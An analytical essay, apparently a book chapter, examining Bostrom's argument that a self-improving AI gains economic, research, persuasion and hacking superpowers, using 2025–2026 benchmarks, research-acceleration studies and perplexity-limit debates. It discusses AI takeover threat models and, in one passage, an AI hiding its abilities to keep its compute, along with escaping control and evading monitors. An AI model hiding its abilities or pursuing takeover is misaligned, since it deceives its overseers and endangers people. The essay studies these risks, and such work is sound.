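Two tests of paid work published in the autumn of 2025 produced very different results. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compared models' work with that of experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The best model matched or beat the professionals in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, including architectural designs and animated videos. The best agent completed only 2.5% of them well enough for a reasonable client to accept.

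Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither figure describes what they can do now. But the tests appeared within weeks of each other, and the gap between their results still helps to explain what paid work involves. GDPval tasks mostly had a clear brief and required one piece of work. The freelance projects were often longer, combined several kinds of file and had to be usable as a whole, because a client has little use for an animated advertisement that is only mostly finished. A model could therefore match a professional on most steps of a job and still seldom complete it.

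A system that passed both tests perfectly would not necessarily earn much. Suppose a translation agency charges £300 to translate a contract and starts using an AI that can do it for 30p. At first, the agency keeps nearly all the difference. When its rivals start renting the same model, they compete on price until a translation costs little more than 30p plus the cost of having someone take responsibility for it. The machines may then translate far more contracts than before while bringing in far less money, with most of the benefit going to the clients.

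Bostrom defines the economic productivity superpower by what a system can do, but the money it earns can buy influence only if someone receives it and is free to spend it. An AI's owner can keep more of that money if nobody else has an AI as good, or if long contracts tie customers to the firm. An ordinary company with a mediocre AI could also become very rich if it owned the only port in the region.

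An AI acting for itself would also need a person or company to own property and sign contracts for it, because it generally cannot do either in its own name. Customers often pay for someone they can hold responsible. A town that orders a bridge wants an engineer who will lose her licence if it falls down, even if a program did all the calculations. An AI might solve this by recruiting a human partner, but its income would then depend on social manipulation, or at least on finding someone who wants a share.

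Gains in output can also come long after a technology is adopted. The economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how many American factories at first replaced their steam engine with an electric motor and changed little else. The large productivity gains came decades later, after factories had given individual machines their own motors and rearranged the work.

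In October 2026, agents in OpenAI's research department ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, The Rundown AI reported, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, each researcher would be getting 6.7 times as much done as they would alone. The researchers seem to value the agents much less than that. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 people without them, then agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is a rough calculation from a hypothetical question, but a gain of that size would be enormous for most businesses.

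### Intelligence amplification

OpenAI can use its agents' research to build better agents, without having to find customers for it, so it is a good place to look for the beginnings of Bostrom's self-improving system. A second OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) but published in November, estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

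The average hides large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but they failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, as Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported. Suppose a job takes a person h hours, checking an agent's attempt takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If a failed attempt is worthless, delegating the job takes an average of c + (1 − p)h hours of human time. For a three-hour job that takes 45 minutes to check, the saving depends heavily on p:

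| Agent's success rate | Average human time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1 hour 23 minutes | 54% |
| 46% | 2 hours 22 minutes | 21% |
| 25% | 3 hours | None |

On these assumptions, an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time saves nothing. Quicker checking would change this, and researchers can also run several agents at once and do something else in the meantime. But if a company's agents monitor training well and write poor serving code, its staff will soon spend most of their time on serving code. OpenAI similarly said in September that it expected the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks.

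That earlier report divided research into six stages, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents did more at every stage than they had in January, but high-level planning still accounted for very little of what they wrote. People set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

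Self-improvement also needs computing power, which the owner controls. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted the model to more secure research environments. The following week, Astra-class models' share of computing power in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59%. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost. A model improving itself might lose its hardware to another model because it had become too good at something else. An AI that expected this would have a reason to hide its abilities, as the AI in Bostrom's story does.

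### Whether AI can choose good research

Agents could run experiments well but still waste time on the wrong ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of judgement by asking a model to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

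The test has only 92 pairs. Random guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a score of 60% is only about two standard errors better than guessing. If several models take the test, the best may reach such a score by luck. The disappointing results from newer models may therefore not mean that judgement has got worse, but there is no sign that it has improved along with programming, where models have progressed rapidly.

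The experts' choices may also be wrong. They were predicting which project would be more useful, and the only way to find out is to carry out both. Research managers have the same trouble evaluating people, since a researcher who disagrees with all her colleagues may have bad judgement or be years ahead of them.

OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report gave mixed evidence. They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas.

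Poor judgement matters less when experiments are quick and use little compute. An agent that can test an idea in an hour might try a hundred and keep the best. A company can't do this when each training run takes months and uses a whole data centre. It has to choose among ideas that worked in small experiments, some of which will fail at full scale. An AI with weak judgement could therefore speed up thousands of small improvements and still depend on people for the few largest decisions.

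### How much faster AI research has become

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an eleven-week study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed Anthropic employees and examined internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

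The estimate is quite uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

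Bostrom's story requires more than a doubling of speed. In that story, each improvement makes the next one easier, so the rate of progress should keep rising, from perhaps twice the old rate to four times and then eight. One measurement can't distinguish this from a single jump that levels off when the easier tasks have been automated. METR could find out which is happening by repeating the study every few months, if Anthropic kept giving it the data.

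The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether models are gaining the other powers on Bostrom's list. The argument that self-improvement leads to every other superpower assumes that gains in AI research will carry over to all of them. The evidence from 2026 supports this for some powers. Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview as a general model, yet it could find flaws in almost every piece of software the company pointed it at, and weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. The same training improved several powers at once, so the model didn't have to convert one into another.

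Those are all areas in which a computer can quickly check whether a model has succeeded. Companies can train a model on millions of such tasks, and the model can correct its own mistakes as it works. They can't do the same for ten-year business strategies, and they would need many laboratories to do it for biology. If faster AI research mainly produces models that are better at what computers can check, self-improvement will produce excellent hacking and mathematics long before it produces excellent military strategy. The AI in Bostrom's story would then have to begin its covert phase with superhuman hacking skills and fairly ordinary judgement about when to use them.

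## Whether one quantity underlies the different abilities

An AI that gets better at mathematics will also get better at military strategy only if the two abilities have something in common. In a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson made fun of the idea that all mental abilities share a master principle. He imagined somebody who discovers a theory of betterness, uses it to improve his health, his work and the theory itself, and ends up running the world. Nobody worries about this, because there is no common method for improving jokes and armies. Hanson thought a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much like a comprehensive theory of betterness. He believed such theories could exist but were unlikely to give anyone great power.

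One reader replied that the comparison was unfair because nothing could improve both a cup of tea and a car, while the same mechanism might well support many kinds of thinking. A runner who strengthens her heart will also swim and cycle better, and a mind that learns faster from its mistakes might likewise improve at most things. This answers Hanson's joke, but it shows only that a shared mechanism is plausible. An ability may also depend on skills that the mechanism doesn't supply, just as a strong heart does little for someone who never learned to swim.

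Another of Hanson's readers doubted that an AI could tell whether a change to its own code had made it more intelligent or just insane. Someone else suggested trial and error, such as adding artificial neurons and seeing whether the program ran mazes better. That would work for mazes, but an AI that kept every change that improved its maze-running would become a better strategist only if both skills depended on the same underlying ability.

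### Three meanings of intelligence

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), James Fodor accused Bostrom of using "intelligence" in three senses. Sometimes it means a range of abilities that covers all or nearly all the mental work people can do (p. 22 of Bostrom's book), sometimes a single measurable quantity similar to IQ (pp. 70 and 76), and sometimes skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end (p. 107).

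Fodor argues that Bostrom needs different senses at different steps. Bostrom first says that an AI which surpasses us at every cognitive task will surpass us at designing AI, since that is a cognitive task. Here intelligence is a range of abilities. The AI then improves itself, and the improved version works faster still. Bostrom describes this with an equation in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of doing so. If the effort is proportional to the system's own intelligence, I, and the difficulty stays constant, then

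dI/dt = kI

where k is a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially. But I has to be a number, and a range of abilities is not a number.

Bostrom could treat intelligence as one quantity throughout. Fodor then sees no reason why a system with a great deal of it must be good at designing AI, let alone at persuasion. It is easy to imagine a machine that passes every IQ test and is useless at improving AI, as Bostrom's own example of an AI with an IQ of 6,455 suggests. Skill at prediction and planning wouldn't be enough either, because manipulating people also takes fluent language and much else. Fodor rates how plausible each outcome is under each meaning:

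| Outcome | Range of human tasks | Single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |

He admits that these ratings are vague and subjective. One of them seems too generous to Bostrom, since a machine that could merely do every task a human can would fall far short of any superpower.

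A commenter on Fodor's post called the single quantity a red herring, because an AI could improve in several ways at once. A little algebra supports this. Suppose that skill at mathematics, m, helps a system to get better at programming, p, and that programming helps it equally to get better at mathematics:

dp/dt = km and dm/dt = kp

Adding the two equations gives d(p + m)/dt = k(p + m). The total grows exponentially, as the quantity I does in Bostrom's equation, even though the two abilities have no common source. Fodor is therefore wrong that explosive growth needs a single quantity.

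But suppose the system also has some skill at persuasion, s, which neither mathematics nor programming improves. Then s stays where it started while the other two grow rapidly. We could call p + m "intelligence", but we couldn't infer s from a high value. The growth could also stall if AI research needed a further ability that wasn't improving, such as judgement about which experiments to run. Fodor raises this possibility when he says that the abilities may have to improve in the right balance. The abilities of OpenAI's agents are unbalanced in this way, since the agents are far better at some research tasks than at others.

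The commenter's reply defends the fast takeoff but not the six superpowers. Bostrom could defend both if every ability helped to improve the others, or if all the abilities depended on something the AI could increase.

The same commenter thought that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all human reasoning ability. He or she gave the example of Tim Ferriss, an author and investor who has learned many languages and credits his success to general habits such as learning how to learn. A second commenter suspected that many people follow such habits, and that the few who happen to succeed then tell stories about their methods. Settling the question would require looking at everyone who tried the habits, not just the famous cases. This kind of check is fairly easy for AI models, since researchers can give hundreds of them the same tests.

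### What a general factor is

A *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests. Suppose four models take three tests:

| Model | Coding | Law | Mathematics | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 |

The average score on every test is 50. Someone who knew only the models' averages, in the last column, could guess most of the scores fairly well. If we measure variation as the sum of the scores' squared distances from 50, the averages account for 88% of it. The other 12% comes from differences between coding and mathematics. A and D are 20 points better at coding than at mathematics, and the reverse is true of B and C.

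Researchers use principal component analysis to find such dimensions in larger tables. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. In this table, that sum is the average. The second component captures the most of the remaining variation.

A large first component can arise in different ways, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about what produces the one in human test scores. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that all mental tests draw on one general intelligence. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern could arise without it. Suppose people have 100 unrelated small skills and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, which gives a correlation of about 0.5, even though no skill is general. Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities may instead correlate because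 each helps the others to develop, as p and m do in the equations above.

Whether Spearman or Thomson was right matters to someone who hopes to raise every ability by improving one thing. That could work if Spearman was right, but if Thomson was, improving one skill would help only with the tests that use it. An employer who uses test scores to choose staff doesn't need to know which explanation is right, and neither does someone who uses the disputed factor for human groups to pick a good team.

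### General factors in AI models

In 2023, David Ilić analysed 1,232 language models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found that a single general factor accounted for about 85% of the variation in scores. The factor's correlation with model size was only 0.49. A year later, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one component accounted for about 80% of the variation in public models' scores, and three together for about 97%. Those models are long out of date, and most of the tests were short questions with known answers.

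The best-known current measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests, or benchmarks, into one score for each model. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In simple form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. If one benchmark became too easy years ago and another came out last month, the index can still compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the two.

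The formula gives each model only one capability number, so it cannot reveal a second ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in late 2025, looked for one using a principal component analysis of the index's data, which then covered 39 benchmarks. The index predicted individual scores well, but the first component captured only about half of the variation, much less than in the earlier studies.

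The difference may be due to the tests, since the newer ones included operating a computer, playing games and understanding videos as well as answering questions. Many scores were also missing, and the researcher estimated each one from the five most similar cases, which could make the results look tidier or messier than they were. Half is still a lot for one dimension, and all the benchmarks with the most influence on it counted in the same direction, so models that did well at science questions also tended to do well at programming and competition mathematics.

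The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest all came from OpenAI.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so a company that increases it improves its models at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. The researcher thought Claudiness was slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics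 as a side effect.

That weakness did not last, as Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis a year later. General improvements may have lifted its mathematics too, as we would expect in the deep world, or Anthropic may have trained it heavily in mathematics. Outsiders would need to know what went into the training to tell which.

If one quantity underlies the different abilities, Bostrom's self-improving AI could become more persuasive without trying to, by raising its general ability. Otherwise, it would have to find data and computing power separately for persuasion, strategy and each of the other superpowers, though it might still acquire them all.

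### Growth that all models share

Children grow taller and learn many words between the ages of four and fourteen, so height and vocabulary would correlate strongly in a group of mixed ages. Among children born in the same month, the correlation would nearly vanish. Different abilities can likewise correlate across models released over several years. If the four models in the worked table came out in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, the general factor might reflect little more than their release dates.

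The effect can be large. Suppose each of two abilities is the sum of a shared part, which grows from year to year, and a separate part unrelated to the other ability. If the shared part has variance G and each separate part has variance S, the correlation between the abilities is G/(G + S). With G = 9 and S = 1, the correlation is 0.9. Among models from the same month, G is close to zero, so the correlation is too.

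Each year companies train AI models with more computing power, more data and better software. Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. A new model therefore tends to beat an old one at almost everything, whether or not the abilities are otherwise related.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the models tested on them. The median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories. This small difference suggests that one ability underlies them all, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that correlations run higher when the models span many years, since models that far apart differ on almost any task. A better test would compare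 models of about the same age and cost.

Different AI abilities do improve together, and treating this shared growth as one quantity is harmless for some purposes. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of predicting how well AI agents would score. Some of these first predicted an overall measure, such as the first principal component, and then used it to predict the score on a particular test. This can work as long as companies keep improving all the abilities together. It could fail for an AI that escaped with a fixed amount of hardware and no new data, because the resources that had raised all its abilities together would no longer be growing.

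The units also make comparison difficult. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4. He compares the Epoch index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same size as the step from 85 to 100. This is a problem for Bostrom's equation. Suppose an index rises by 10 points every year. If each 10 points means twice as much useful research, research output grows exponentially while the index rises linearly, so we can't tell from the index alone whether intelligence is exploding. We would have to measure something with units of its own, such as how long the AI takes to complete a given piece of research.

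### What the tests leave out

In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, quotes him while objecting that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. Boring meant his definition as a modest starting point, but it would have odd results for AI models. The most influential benchmarks in Epoch AI's 2025 analysis cover science, programming, mathematics, computer-aided design and several games, so a model's intelligence would include its ability to run a factory in the game Factorio but not its ability to persuade a real factory owner to sell.

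Persuasion is missing mainly because it is expensive to test. A company can run a mathematics test overnight and have a computer mark it, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues needed almost 77,000 people for their persuasion experiments. Strategic plans can't be marked against an answer key, and their success depends on opponents who may learn from the last round. Organisation is even harder to test, since a fair test would need many agents or people to work together for weeks or months. One influential benchmark puts an agent to work in a simulated company, but following a manager's instructions falls far short of building a company that can beat its rivals.

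These omissions matter because five of Bostrom's six superpowers are about something other than improving AI, and the tests cover those five very unevenly. The tests provide a good deal of evidence about programming, which hacking and technology research both use, but almost none that a model which gains 20 points on the index will also get better at holding an alliance together.

The limited evidence suggests that the missing abilities may not even form one group. The conversations that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that got the most petition signatures. Meta's Diplomacy program, Cicero, was much better at tactics than at deceiving people. Neither result rules out a general factor that covers persuasion and strategy, because a factor can be strong and still have many exceptions. But we can't infer one from tests that left both out.

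Researchers could check this fairly easily once they had the scores. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, a LessWrong post, groups 50 benchmarks by which models do well on them, ignoring what the questions are about. Researchers could add results for persuasion, negotiation, long strategy games and managing other agents, using models from the same few months. If the new scores rose and fell with the old ones, a single number would be a much better guide to the abilities on Bostrom's list than it is now.

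### Perplexity as a yardstick

Whether one quantity underlies AI's different abilities became a practical question in November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they wanted AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Such limits require a way to measure capability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier.

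Pachocki's measure is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Before training a language model to be a useful assistant, a company pretrains it to predict the next token in an enormous amount of writing. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The average loss over a long text is the log-perplexity, and the perplexity is e raised to that power. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

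Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques for giving AI particular abilities mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, learning to predict what comes next. The idea is attractive because a model has to follow a proof to predict its next line, and understanding what both sides want in a negotiation helps it predict the next offer. If he is right, we live in something close to Epoch AI's deep world, and perplexity measures the underlying ability directly.

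OpenAI also published its models' log-perplexity on a sample of its own code, which measures how well they predict what programmers write. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1, and Pachocki's range corresponds to about 2.0. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

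Those few hundredths of a point are, by themselves, a poor guide to what a model can do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Mowshowitz also notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Users saw ChatGPT get much better over that period.

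Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code and is rewarded for success. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) gives Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

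| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss roughly indicates the least it will be able to do, but not the most.

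The second drawback he gives is that companies could cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that is brilliant but never uses the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but there may be subtler ones.

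Perplexity can also mislead without cheating, because it penalizes overconfidence. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 70%, while another gets 85% right and always gives its answer 99%. The second is more accurate, but its log-perplexity is worse, at 0.70 against 0.53, because its rare mistakes are penalized so heavily. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves in general that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy is sufficiently higher.

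The third drawback is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026).

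Nobody knows how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated it from models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose about half as fast as the leading models' scores (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov is not sure it would. Larsen and colleagues think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training alone. They still favour a limit, because a partial slowdown is better than none and the companies could add other limits later.

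Kaplan's figures show that perplexity does not underlie every ability, but they don't rule out some other single quantity that does. He compared perplexity with another single number, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Pretraining and reinforcement learning might both raise the same general ability. The index also has gaps, since it relies mostly on internal benchmarks, according to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

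His own proposal, as Faisal describes it, would have companies track three things rather than a single score: a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If general capability reliably predicted the other two, measuring them separately would add little.

None of the three measures covers persuasion, and a perplexity limit might not restrain it. In the British experiments, a small open model matched the older GPT-4o in persuasiveness without getting better at predicting text.

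## How the risk argument changes when each claim is counted separately

The estimated chance of an AI takeover depends on how many abilities the AI would need and whether it would gain them together. So two people can agree on how likely each ability is and still reach very different estimates of the chance of a takeover.

In this made-up example, an AI has a 50% chance of gaining each of four of Bostrom's powers: self-improvement, planning, persuasion and hacking. The figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. If the four are independent, like coin tosses, and a takeover requires all of them, the chance that the AI gets what it needs is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If they are independent but any one is enough, the AI falls short only when it gains none, so the chance is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 93.75%. But if the AI always gains either all four or none, the chance is 50% whether a takeover requires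 one power or all four.

| What a takeover requires | Independent powers | Correlation of 0.5 | Powers that rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four powers | 6.25% | 28% | 50% |
| Self-improvement, planning, and either persuasion or hacking | 18.75% | 34% | 50% |
| Any one power | 93.75% | 72% | 50% |

Treating the powers as one quantity means using the last column. This overstates the risk in scenarios that need every power and understates it in scenarios where one is enough. The middle row is closest to Bostrom's own takeover story, in which hacking can replace persuasion but nothing can replace self-improvement or planning. The middle column is probably the most realistic, since AI scores on different tests correlate strongly with each other, but the tests don't cover several of the powers.

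The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the usual names for these two kinds of estimate. In a conjunctive model, a disaster requires several conditions to hold at once, while in a disjunctive model any one of several conditions can cause it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of the risk from power-seeking AI has six conditions that must all be true, whereas Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes many things that could each lead to catastrophe. The entry calls both kinds of model simplifications, because a real disaster might require either A and B together or C alone.

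Even Carlsmith's model contains an "or". According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), his capability condition requires only that AI systems outperform the best humans at "some set of tasks" that bring significant power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. With the made-up figures above, someone who thought the condition required all four powers instead of any one of them would get a total 15 times lower, without disagreeing with Carlsmith about the facts.

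### An AI that excels only where it matters

The best argument that separate counting raises the estimated risk comes from Kaj Sotala's 2018 post *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. He points out that people worry about superintelligence because by assumption it has the abilities needed for a takeover. An AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying, though it might not count as superintelligent. Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. The chapter that the post summarises, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence.

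Sotala uses this to answer the common objection that we needn't worry about superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions. A burglar who can open any safe is a problem for banks even if he lacks many other skills. If abilities are only loosely related, a dangerous one may even appear early, in a system that seems unimpressive in most other ways.

How much ability an AI needs to be dangerous depends on the world's defences. Its skill at designing pathogens matters less if the world is good at detecting and treating new diseases. Sometimes no special skill is necessary, since a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. Sotala rightly offers this as evidence that superintelligence isn't required, but the person is dangerous because of their authority, which isn't a cognitive capability.

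He also considers outcomes short of world domination. An AI has a "major strategic advantage" if it could cause a global catastrophe, which he defines as at least ten million deaths. It might attack despite poor odds if it expected a rival AI to move first and leave it with worse odds. If twenty such systems each had a 5% chance of success and tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. Many of the failed attempts could also do terrible damage before anyone contained them.

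A long list of routes to disaster can be misleading, however, because each route requires several steps. An engineered pandemic requires a pathogen that works, a laboratory or an accomplice, and a release that health authorities don't contain. A route with five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, succeeds about 3% of the time. Ten such routes give a total of 27%, which is high but far from certain. The total also can't exceed the probability of any step that all the routes share. If there is only a 10% chance that an AI will ever turn against people, the risk from AIs acting on their own can't exceed 10%, however many routes they have. Someone who uses Sotala's method therefore has to write out the steps, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) criticizes how few people have done so.

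Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, also replaced "intelligence" with specific tasks but reached the opposite conclusion. He chose prediction because hacking and manipulation consist partly of predicting what networks and people will do. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or using better data. Its accuracy can't exceed that of a perfect calculation, and its hardware limits its speed. It has no intelligent way to choose the assumptions that it doesn't learn from data. More hardware and better data have to come from outside the system, so rewriting its own code can improve its predictions only up to a limit.

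Benthall also changed Bostrom's equation for self-improvement so that the difficulty of improving, and not just the effort, rises with intelligence, I:

dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)

As I becomes large, the rate approaches the constant a/c, so intelligence eventually grows linearly rather than exponentially. An AI that went from 1 to 2 on some scale in its first year would reach 1,024 after ten years if growth were exponential, but only 11 if it were linear.

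The limits Benthall describes are real, but he doesn't show that they are close. An AI at a large company doesn't have to find its own hardware and data, because its owners keep buying more of both. His argument works best against an AI that tries to improve alone. It also has little bearing on an AI that is already good enough at one dangerous task and doesn't need to improve.

### Intelligence and power

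The best case for a lower estimate separates intelligence from power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which proposes "unpacking intelligence into distinct underlying concepts, capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Roughly, capability is what a system can do in a test, and power is how much it can change the world.

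Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that many limits to an AI's power lie outside the system, so the AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Radiology is the clearest example. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, notes that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. That forecast apparently doesn't depend on anyone having found a skill at which radiologists still beat AI. Kapoor makes the general point in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems gain real-world power only after people and institutions make certain choices.

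Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, develops the same distinction in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because he can draw on his society's knowledge and organisation. An AI with only human-level intelligence would need similar help.

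Grace doesn't think this makes AI systems harmless, because she expects them to absorb written knowledge and coordinate better than people do. But Bob's power also depends on whether anyone employs him, pays him or listens to him, and people could refuse to do any of these for an AI. If a company owns the AI and keeps what it earns, the AI has no earnings to save. We also shouldn't expect a system somewhat cleverer than one person to invent better weapons than a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with help from the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

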